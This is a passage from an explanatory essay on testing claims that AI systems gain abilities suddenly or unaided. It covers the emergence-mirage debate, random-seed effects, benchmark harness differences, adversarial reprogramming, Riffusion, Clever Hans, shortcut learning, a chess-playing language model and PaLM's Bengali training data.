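Berti and colleagues think the mirage argument is overstated. They object that one graph seems to show smooth progress partly because its logarithmic axis makes a rise from below 10% accuracy to nearly 100% look gentle. That is fair, though the same axis also shows that the small models weren't at zero. They also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched for leaps. The search divided the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models and counted only results above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, although most people would call the last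 step a leap. The 92% figure doesn't depend on this cutoff, because it comes from the hand-labelled cases.

A more basic objection is that partial credit can reward answers nobody wants. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the dispute depends on what a measure indicates about mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical form. All-or-nothing success is often what matters in practice, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Users may therefore be right to say that a system suddenly became useful, even if it improved gradually. But the argument from surprise to agency requires a sudden change in the system itself, and a graded measure is better evidence of whether one occurred.

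Some jumps appear to persist under graded measures, though not every example is convincing. Berti and colleagues list four tasks, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The evidence for translation uses BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference version. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU also has sharp thresholds. For example, a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. A jump in BLEU could therefore still be an effect of the scoring.

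*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained more than 30 language models and compared them by their loss on the training text instead of their size. A small model that trains for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one, and models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. If loss falls smoothly with size, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size, which could explain some of the leaps Wei and colleagues reported.

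Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two examination tests with graded measures, including the Brier score, and found the same turning point. The Brier score was already improving before that point, but the models did no better than a model that gives every option the same probability. On a question with four options, such a model gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong can improve its score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. So while all-or-nothing measures can hide progress, a better graded score doesn't always mean the model has made any.

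Still, Du and colleagues found that performance began to climb gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into symbols. Berti and colleagues cite later work in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities after a change in the type of data, so loss isn't always a reliable guide to ability.

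Some tasks require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage view. The result proves that a size threshold can be real, but most of the leaps that Wei and colleagues catalogued involve messier tasks for which nobody has shown such a minimum.

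Researchers have also seen abrupt changes while a single network trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. None of these measures has a scoring cutoff, so a cutoff is unlikely to have caused the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported leaps but not all.

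### Why one training run is not enough

Training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the network's starting parameters and, usually, the order of its training data. Most comparisons of models by size include only one training run at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much results vary with the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

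If 10%, 50% and 90% of training runs succeed at three increasing network sizes, a researcher who trains one network of each size has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of seeing the smallest fail and the largest succeed. That result looks like a single leap, which is equally likely to appear at the second size or the third. Each network really did learn the task or fail to learn it, but the apparent threshold depends largely on the random seeds.

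The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one symbol of the answer. They also found a true minimum size, since no run succeeded until the networks had enough layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single series of models could easily give the wrong threshold.

A second experiment used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, to test 80 copies of a small language model whose final layers the researchers had randomized again. When a tenth of the further training data was exam material, some copies scored near 0% and others at least 25%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the copies near 0% hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Part of the sudden "ability" was knowing to reply with a valid option. Anyone deciding what a system learned when its score rose from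 zero should first read its answers from before and after the rise.

Averaging over many models can hide real leaps. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) examined two collections of public language models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp leap on any of 12 tests. That is evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears, but it doesn't show that each model learned gradually, because models that leap at different sizes produce a gradual average.

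*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about single networks. It uses copies saved during the training of 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the correct next symbol stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. The timing varied with the seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did.

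Even a graph of probability can hide early progress. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 150 is a large improvement in loss but looks flat on a scale from 0 to 1. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with artificial data help with this problem because the loss itself stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. They trained a one-layer network to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits of the input. Its loss, which does not depend on a scoring cutoff, fell in steps, each as the network learned the rule for one output digit.

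### The same model with two harnesses

A score also depends on the harness around the model. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

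The Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

The two best scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

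| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Someone who saw the Standard result at high effort and, hours later, the Provider Adapter result would have seen the score rise from 54.8% to 99.9%, even though the model's parameters were unchanged.

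OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in the same direction when it tested Astra.

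ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies fairly and uses the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory its developer intended, so neither harness gives the one true score. But a comparison is misleading if it switches harnesses between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW itself had published without a warning. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 37 points of the 92-point gap therefore came from Astra's change of harness and setting.

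The remaining 55 points are a real difference between two models, but not a change within either one. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page for Astra, called the result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", but that describes a series of products. To show that Astra itself acquired the ability suddenly, someone would have to test copies of the model saved at different points in training, all with the same harness.

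### What a confirmed jump establishes

For the image recognizer, the equivalent test needs copies of the network saved at different stages of training. An investigator would give each copy the same pictures, run the outputs through the same decoder, and score the results on a graded scale, perhaps the share of notes that fit the key. Listeners could also rate each piece from 0 to 10 without knowing which copy produced it. Their ratings alone might mislead, because people may hear only noise until enough notes fit together and then suddenly hear a tune. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the timing was luck. If nobody had connected a decoder before the day of the first sonata, there are no earlier observations, and the ability may seem sudden only because nobody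 had listened before.

If the jump remains after these checks, the investigator has good evidence that the network's behaviour changed over a short stretch of training, but the cause is still unknown. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers don't yet know which abrupt changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues report a stricter view from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence in the scientific sense. In their view, researchers must find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, because without one the word "emergence" may describe only the observer's surprise.

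A confirmed jump is also very weak evidence of agency. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some networks learned to add longer numbers while others of the same size didn't, even though they had the same training procedure and differed only in their random seeds. There is no need to suppose that the successful ones wanted to add. A smooth curve wouldn't rule out agency, since a system could come to pursue a goal gradually. All these measurements require somebody to run the network, so they can show when it became able to compose, but not whether it would ever do so unasked.

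## Check whether people supplied the ability

The second check is to trace the path from the first input to the finished piece and mark every point where a person made a choice, including choices they didn't notice making. People chose the pictures that went into the recognizer and decided how its scores would become notes. The music could have come from either decision.

### How much music an image recognizer can put out

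Suppose the recognizer has 1,000 labels and the decoder uses only the top one for each picture. Each picture can then contribute at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

A short melody needs much more. If it has 64 notes, each with one of 12 pitches and one of four lengths, there are 48 possibilities per note. That is about 5.6 bits per note and 357 bits for the whole melody, so the recognizer has to label at least 36 pictures before its top labels could specify the melody. If someone says the recognizer composed the melody from one photograph through this decoder, nearly all of the information in the melody came from somewhere else.

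The full list of scores holds more information than the top label because it has 1,000 numbers with several digits each, so one picture might be enough. But somebody still has to decide which digits stand for which notes, and there are a great many ways to do that.

Whoever maps the recognizer's labels to notes can produce any tune. If the recognizer gives 64 pictures 64 different labels, a person who has seen the labels can assign the first one to the opening note of "Ode to Joy", the second to the next note, and so on. Even if the map is fixed in advance, with about 20 labels for each of the 48 notes, she can still produce the tune by choosing the pictures. If "cat" maps to C, she shows the recognizer a cat for each C in the tune, and it only has to label the picture correctly.

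A decoder can also have music built into it. If it stores 1,000 finished melodies and the top label selects one, the recognizer has supplied at most 10 of the 357 bits, or less than 3%. Musical rules in the decoder have a less obvious effect. A major key uses seven of the 12 pitches, so if 64 notes are drawn at random from all 12, the chance that every note belongs to a given major key is (7/12)⁶⁴, or about one in a quadrillion. If the programmer who wrote the decoder gave it only those seven pitches, the piece is certain to stay in key, and the programmer is responsible for that.

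So an investigator should keep the pictures but replace the recognizer's labels with random ones, or with those of an untrained copy of the network, and run these through the decoder. If listeners like the resulting pieces just as much, the recognizer has added nothing they can hear. The comparison is fair only if nobody changed the decoder after seeing the outputs.

### Recognizers that count squares and read DNA

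In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) gave six image recognizers a new task, counting squares, without changing the networks. The recognizers had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The researchers drew between one and ten white squares in a small picture, 36 pixels on a side, and placed it in the middle of a picture 299 pixels on a side. They could adjust the border around it, which had 264,315 colour values, three for each pixel. They also assigned ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so that "White Shark" meant three squares and "Ostrich" meant ten.

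Then they ran the usual training procedure on the border instead of on the network, to make the label for the right number more probable. In symbols, the procedure looked for the border W that minimizes

−log P(right label | squares + border W) + λ × (size of W)²

where the second term discourages extreme values. Once this was finished, the same border worked for every new picture of squares. The researchers repeated the procedure with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In all these tasks, guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

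| Task | Accuracy across the six recognizers |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Reading digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Sorting CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| Reading digits, using untrained networks | 10% to 45% for five, 93% for one |

People supplied the task, the examples with their right answers, the border and the table of labels. The networks also contributed something. The last row suggests that what they had learned from photographs helped them read digits, though Elsayed and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation, that random parameters are badly scaled. Shuffling the pixels removed any resemblance between the digits and ordinary photographs but hardly changed accuracy, so the networks were not relying on that resemblance.

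The method works only because the border can affect how the network processes the squares. In a linear calculation, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results, the border would add the same amount to a label's score whatever the squares showed. The border could then make the system output "Ostrich" more often, but could not make it count the squares.

An observer who tested one of these recognizers before and after someone added the border would see a sudden cross-domain ability, although no parameter had changed. The researchers also hid a border and a shuffled digit in an ordinary photograph, using changes too faint to notice easily, and the network still read digits, though less accurately. An investigator therefore needs the exact input files and their history, because looking at the pictures may reveal nothing.

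*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* showed the same for text. Its 2018 experiments got networks trained on surnames to sort questions by type. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) used image recognizers to classify text and DNA, which is closer to going from pictures to music. They gave each word or DNA letter its own small tile of pixels and arranged the tiles in rows to form a picture. A program adjusted the tiles' colours until an unmodified recognizer gave useful labels. They assigned ten of the recognizer's original labels to each new answer and chose the answer whose group contained the highest-scoring label.

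One task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. Four recognizers classified 92% to 95% of 60-letter sequences correctly. Two networks designed for sequences and trained from scratch got 84% and 93%. On a second DNA task, deciding whether a 500-letter sequence wraps around a certain protein, the recognizers got 78% to 83% and the two sequence networks got 85% and 87%. Three of the recognizers scored between 81% and 97% on four text tasks, such as telling good reviews from bad.

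The text results are less impressive than they look, because simple statistics on which words occur, with no neural network, gave 88% to 97% on the same tasks. The best reprogrammed system for film reviews also used an untrained network, so much of its accuracy must have come from the tiles. Letter statistics did far worse on splice junctions, reaching 72% at best, so that task is better evidence that the recognizers contributed something. Even so, one untrained recognizer got 91% on it, against 95% after training on photographs, while two other untrained ones got only about 50%. The contribution of training depends on the network, so an investigator has to compare trained and untrained versions of the one being studied.

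The method suggests how an image recognizer could compose tunes, though none of these recognizers did. Somebody could draw the notes so far as tiles, assign ten labels to each of the 48 possible next notes, and adjust the tiles using existing melodies. A short program would add each chosen note to the next picture. The recognizer would then produce tunes without being modified, and people would have supplied the melodies, the tiles, the table of labels and the program.

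### Riffusion

In December 2022, Seth Forsgren, an entrepreneur, and Hayk Martiros, an engineer, released an image model that could produce music. They made it as a hobby project by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, on spectrograms (Forsgren and Martiros, 2022, *Riffusion*).

A spectrogram is a picture of sound. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and the colour of each pixel shows how strong that frequency is at that moment. A steady low hum appears as a horizontal line near the bottom. Someone could ask the fine-tuned model for a "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo" and get a spectrogram, which another program then turned into audio.

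| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Performed and recorded the sounds | People whom the model's description does not name |
| Trained Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures | Its original developers |
| Assembled spectrograms of short clips, with text describing them | Forsgren and Martiros |
| Fine-tuned the model on those spectrograms | Forsgren and Martiros |
| Wrote a prompt and chose the settings | The user |
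| Generated a new spectrogram | The model |
| Turned the spectrogram into sound | A separate program that Forsgren and Martiros attached |

The user's settings mattered more than the table suggests. According to the news site The Decoder, the public website let users choose one of five starting pictures, which affected the melodic patterns, and one of four levels for how far the output could depart from it. Allowing more departure gave more creative results that kept the beat less well. A prompt for a genre much faster than the starting picture produced poor, generic audio. So some of the rhythm listeners heard came from those five pictures.

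The last step uses a very different decoder from the one that turned labels into notes. A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency but not its phase, meaning where each wave is in its cycle, and the audio depends on both. Wikimedia Commons' *AI-generated audio featuring 1980s synthesiser pop music* names the usual remedy, the Griffin-Lim algorithm. It guesses the phases, makes a sound, compares that sound's spectrogram with the original, corrects the guess, and repeats. The same procedure would turn a spectrogram of a barking dog back into barking, and a photograph of a cat would come out mostly as noise. Because this decoder contains no tunes or rules of harmony, the musical structure must already be in the spectrogram.

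The model therefore deserves some credit, since nobody drew those spectrograms. It learned to make them from examples that Forsgren and Martiros gave it for that purpose. Its text component, which came with Stable Diffusion, also let it respond to many words that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Forsgren and Martiros described the system as Stable Diffusion "with no modifications, just fine-tuned on images of spectrograms". The network's layout was the same, but fine-tuning changes the parameters. Quoting only "with no modifications" would wrongly suggest that the ability appeared without further training. Since the developers had published the steps, users mostly copied them. Some trained their own versions, including one on the music of the band Rammstein, whose style The Decoder found clearly recognizable in the output.

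### Clever Hans

Forsgren and Martiros knew what they had contributed, but people can also supply an answer without knowing it. The best-documented case is that of Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out answers with his foot, and could apparently read, spell, add, name the day of the week for a date, and identify the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten believed in these abilities, and other people got right answers from Hans even when von Osten played no part.

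In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that no one could blame a failure on tiredness. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody knew the answer |
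|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans did no better at music. When Pfungst tested the horse on identifying notes and kept the answers from the questioner, Hans got one of 20 right, and that answer was three taps, a number he tended to give whatever the question. Asked which of the notes C, E, G and A to remove, he tapped 13, then 2, then 3. Pfungst concluded that the horse's "far-famed musical ability was an illusion".

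The calendar test nearly misled the investigator. Hans, the horse, gave the right day for four of 14 dates, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know the days for those four. Hans failed on more remote dates, which the keeper couldn't work out. A bystander can give away the answers in a test, as can the person asking the questions.

To find the signal, Pfungst next put large blinders on Hans, who struggled to see round them. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he clearly couldn't. Earlier trials with blinders that were too small show how a poor control can hide an effect. In those, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly couldn't see the questioner and 72% of the 39 in which nobody could tell whether he had peeked. Von Osten had counted such doubtful trials as ones in which the horse saw nothing.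 Counting them that way here would give about 34 right answers out of 64, or 53%, and Hans would seem to manage quite well without looking.

Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. They made these movements involuntarily, and bystanders who didn't know what to look for never noticed them.

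Pfungst checked the order of events with two observers and two stopwatches. When he was the questioner, his head moved before the horse, Hans, stopped tapping in 92% to 100% of trials. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the figure ranged from 0% to 88% depending on the series. Controlling the movement gave more convincing evidence. Hans failed when questioners suppressed it, and someone who made it deliberately could get him to tap any number.

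Von Osten thought Hans could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly, so he ran his own experiments in which he tried to block the sound. In 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, 95% of the answers were wrong, and in 28 trials without the block, all were right. These results matched his prediction, but when Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave right answers with the sound blocked too. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. An honest owner's experiments can fail in this way because his expectations can influence the results.

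The corresponding control for a composing recognizer is to keep anyone who knows what would count as success from handling the system. One person prepares the pictures, and another runs them through the decoder without knowing what they show.

### The tag that meant "horse"

Researchers now use the horse's name for the same problem in trained networks. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines Clever Hans behaviour as solving a task through unintended cues in the data instead of the relevant features.

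In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design, and the other was a deep network already trained on ImageNet. They were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 80.5% and 81.6% on a standard measure of accuracy.

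The researchers then checked which parts of the picture each classifier was using. Their method works backwards through the calculation and divides the score for "horse" among the picture's pixels. The deep network's largest shares fell on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's fell on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. People had been using this collection to compare classifiers for years without noticing the tags.

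Such a heatmap only suggests a cause, so the researchers edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer detected a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Pfungst got the same sort of evidence by controlling his head movements. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output for the horse photograph.

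The deep network relied on a different shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the edges of the others, and around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network learned to use the blue edges as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing how the software filled them strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, but found it by having a program group similar heatmaps together. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that another deep network, trained on the same photographs, did rely on the tag.

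People helped these classifiers unintentionally, through a photographer's tag or a programmer's choice of padding. These cues appeared in both the training and test pictures, so an ordinary test could not expose them. If the recognizer composes well only from certain pictures, an investigator should look for something those pictures share, such as a caption, a border or a file made by the same person, and then remove it.

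### A chess player suspected of hiding an engine

The unseen helper could also be another program. In September 2023, Slatton (2023) announced that a new OpenAI text model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at a rating of about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. He had previously reported that OpenAI's models couldn't play. This one readily beat the chess program Stockfish at a level he put at 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Elo ratings predict an average score of

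1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

against an opponent rated D points higher. An 1800 player should therefore take about 64% of the points at the first level and 24% at the second, which fits his description.

Carlini (2023) explained in *Playing chess with large language models* that this was odd because, until that week, learning systems that were good at chess had been explicitly designed to play games. This model only continued text. Given the moves so far in standard notation, it wrote a plausible next move, and software Carlini had built passed the moves back and forth.

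Newer models turned out to be worse, which made the result stranger. In November 2024 the blogger dynomight compared a number of language models at chess. Nearly all of them played terribly, but this one played well. Many readers suspected that OpenAI had secretly made the model recognize chess notation and call a chess engine, and at least one was ready to bet that it had cheated this way.

Outsiders couldn't inspect OpenAI's servers, so dynomight tested whether the other models had the same skill but were being given the wrong instructions. According to Willison (2024), the strong model was OpenAI's last that simply continued a text, whereas the weak ones received the game as a conversation. With much better prompts, the chat model GPT-4o played nearly as well as the older model. The conversation format had apparently been hiding an ability that GPT-4o already had, so there is much less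 reason to suspect a special trick in one model.

Training can also produce play of this strength without secret help. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess positions paired with the best move, and the model reached an Elo rating of 1788 in matches against Stockfish. This doesn't show what OpenAI did in 2023, but it does counter the belief that a language model couldn't play that well.

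The wording of a prompt affected how well the model played, which would be strange if an engine were choosing moves from the position alone. A commenter, derefr, pointed out that the model could still be passing chess to a second language model trained mostly on the game. Only OpenAI's records could settle that. A hidden engine is no longer needed to explain the results, though nobody outside the company has strictly disproved it.

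### Questions for a developer

Most of these cases would have taken an afternoon to sort out if somebody had asked the right people for the right records. For the composing recognizer, an investigator could ask its developer:

- Who made or chose each input, and are the original files available, unedited?
- Who wrote the decoder, and had they already seen or heard any of the system's outputs?
- What does the decoder produce from random labels, or from an untrained copy of the network?
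- Did anyone use examples of music to adjust the network, the inputs or the table of labels?
- Which other programs handled the request or the result? Some video models, for instance, have a separate language model that rewrites the user's prompt.
- Did the people who ran the system or judged the music know which result to hope for, and how many pieces did they throw away?
- Can someone outside the company repeat the result with the developer's staff out of the room?

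## Check what the training data already contained

An ability nobody meant to teach the system may still come from examples in its training data. The third check is to look for those examples, including ones that got in by accident and that nobody labelled as part of the new task.

### Why "trained for one task" is ambiguous

"Trained to label pictures" and "trained to predict the next word" describe training objectives but not the pictures or text in the training data. A narrow objective can cover thousands of tasks if the data contain them.

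Next-word prediction is the clearest case. At each word of the training text, the training program adjusts the language model to reduce

loss = −log P(next word | the words before it)

Suppose a web page gives a Bengali sentence followed by its English translation, "The river is high today." Translating the Bengali is the best way to predict the next English word on this page. Without the Bengali, "river" is one of thousands of words that could follow "The". If a model uses the Bengali to raise the probability of "river" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, its loss on that word falls from 6.9 to 0.7.

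The overlap is exact. Engineers who build a dedicated translation system train it to reduce the loss on each word of a translation, given the original sentence and the words translated so far. When a next-word model trains on a page with an original followed by its translation, its total loss is

loss on the original + loss on the translation, given the original

The second term is the translation system's entire objective. The same goes for a page of questions and answers, a program with a comment above each step, or records of chess games, which are one way OpenAI's text model could have learned to play.

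The objective also limits what a system learns from its data. Suppose some of the recognizer's training pictures are pages of music labeled "sheet music". To get the label right, the network only has to distinguish these pages from newspapers and maps. Learning which note tends to follow which would hardly reduce its error, but it would help a network trained to fill in missing parts of the same pages. An investigator therefore needs to know both the data and the objective, and people who describe a surprising system often mention only the objective.

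### The Bengali claim

In April 2023, the correspondent Scott Pelley said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a Google program "adapted on its own" after people asked it questions in Bengali, which he said it was not trained to know, according to BuzzFeed News. The program was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting in Bengali, it could now translate "all of Bengali".

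Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that PaLM had trained on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reports that a paper by Google researchers put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the percentage refers to tokens, the data still included about 200 million tokens of Bengali. Even at five tokens to a word, that is about 40 million words, or 400 novels of 100,000 words each.

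Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, also objected to Manyika's claim. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, said PaLM had trained on basic sentence completion in many languages, but not on translating or answering questions, and had learned to do those things "on its own". This describes the training objective fairly, since nobody had given PaLM a separate translation task, but it doesn't address whether the text contained translations. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had addressed that a year earlier, when he told a conference that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. Anyone with access to the training text could look for such pairs.

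### A search of PaLM's training text

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data for text in two languages that had ended up there unintentionally, which they call incidental bilingualism. Nobody had deliberately included translation examples. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, and the team could examine data that outsiders could not. Half of the data was social media conversations and 27% was web pages. Most of the rest was books, with some computer code, Wikipedia and news.

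The researchers first divided the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document. A program labelled the language of every token and picked out passages with at least ten consecutive tokens of English and, usually, at least five in one of 44 other languages. A second program turned each sentence in those passages into a list of numbers, designed so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists in any language. The researchers counted an English sentence and a foreign one from the same passage as a translation pair if their lists were similar enough. They also filtered out some pairs, such as those in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

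About 1.4% of passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translation pair. The researchers put the total at over 30 million pairs, although their counts for each language add up to about 28 million. These counts ranged from 5,333 for Gujarati to 6.6 million for French. Bengali had 43,046 pairs in 16,138 passages.

Pichai's statement was therefore wrong unless nearly all of these matches are mistakes. Briakou and colleagues warn that their tools probably work better in some languages than in others, and they checked the results by hand only for French. Of 100 passages the first program had classed as English and French, 20 contained translations, another 20 contained related text, such as a summary in the other language, and five were errors. Nobody published a similar check for Bengali. But even if nine out of ten Bengali matches were wrong, more than 4,000 pairs would remain.

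The researchers also tested whether the French pairs were good enough to learn from by training an ordinary translation system from scratch on 3.3 million of them. The system scored 37.3 on BLEU, the measure based on shared word sequences, compared with 38.1 when it trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard translation collection.

The full formula for BLEU is

BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

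Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in a person's translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The length penalty is 1 unless the system's translation is shorter than the human one, when it reduces the score. Suppose a person translates a sentence as "the cat sat on the mat by the door" and the system writes "near" instead of "by". The four shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, so the score is 66. One reasonable change of wording lowers the score by 34 points, which is why good systems score far below 100. In practice, testers add up the counts over the whole test set, here 1,012 sentences, before calculating the shares.

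The search also found the layouts that people had used for translations. Researchers usually ask a language model to translate by writing the name of each language in English, followed by a colon, and this was one of the most frequent layouts in PaLM's data. "French:" introduced a translation 415 times and "Bengali:" twice. A prompt that seemed to bring out an untaught skill therefore had the same form as some of the training text.

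These results also help explain Manyika's remark about prompting in Bengali. When the prompt named the languages in English, only 66.5% of PaLM's translations into Bengali were actually in Bengali. When it named them in Bengali, the figure rose to 99.5%. Translation quality rose from 27.8 to 43.5 on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares sequences of letters instead of words, and reached 47.2 with five worked examples in the prompt. A user who tried these prompts one after another would have seen PaLM apparently pick up Bengali within minutes. Mitchell had given much the same explanation on Twitter, writing that a model trained on Bengali will easily slide into what it knows of the language when prompted in Bengali.

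### Models trained without the translations

Finding translations in the data does not prove that PaLM learned to translate from them. To test whether it did, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and left out different parts of the text. They sorted the text into English, other languages, bilingual text without translations, and text with translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. They replaced each group they removed with the same number of examples from another group, so a drop in score could not come from training on less text.

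The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text of any kind | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing 0.5% of the smaller model's training examples cut its score by 7.4 points, more than half, so rare data can evidently matter a lot. The larger model lost only 1.8 points on this test and 2 to 3 on several others. With five examples in the prompt, for instance, its score fell from 30.4 to 27.4.

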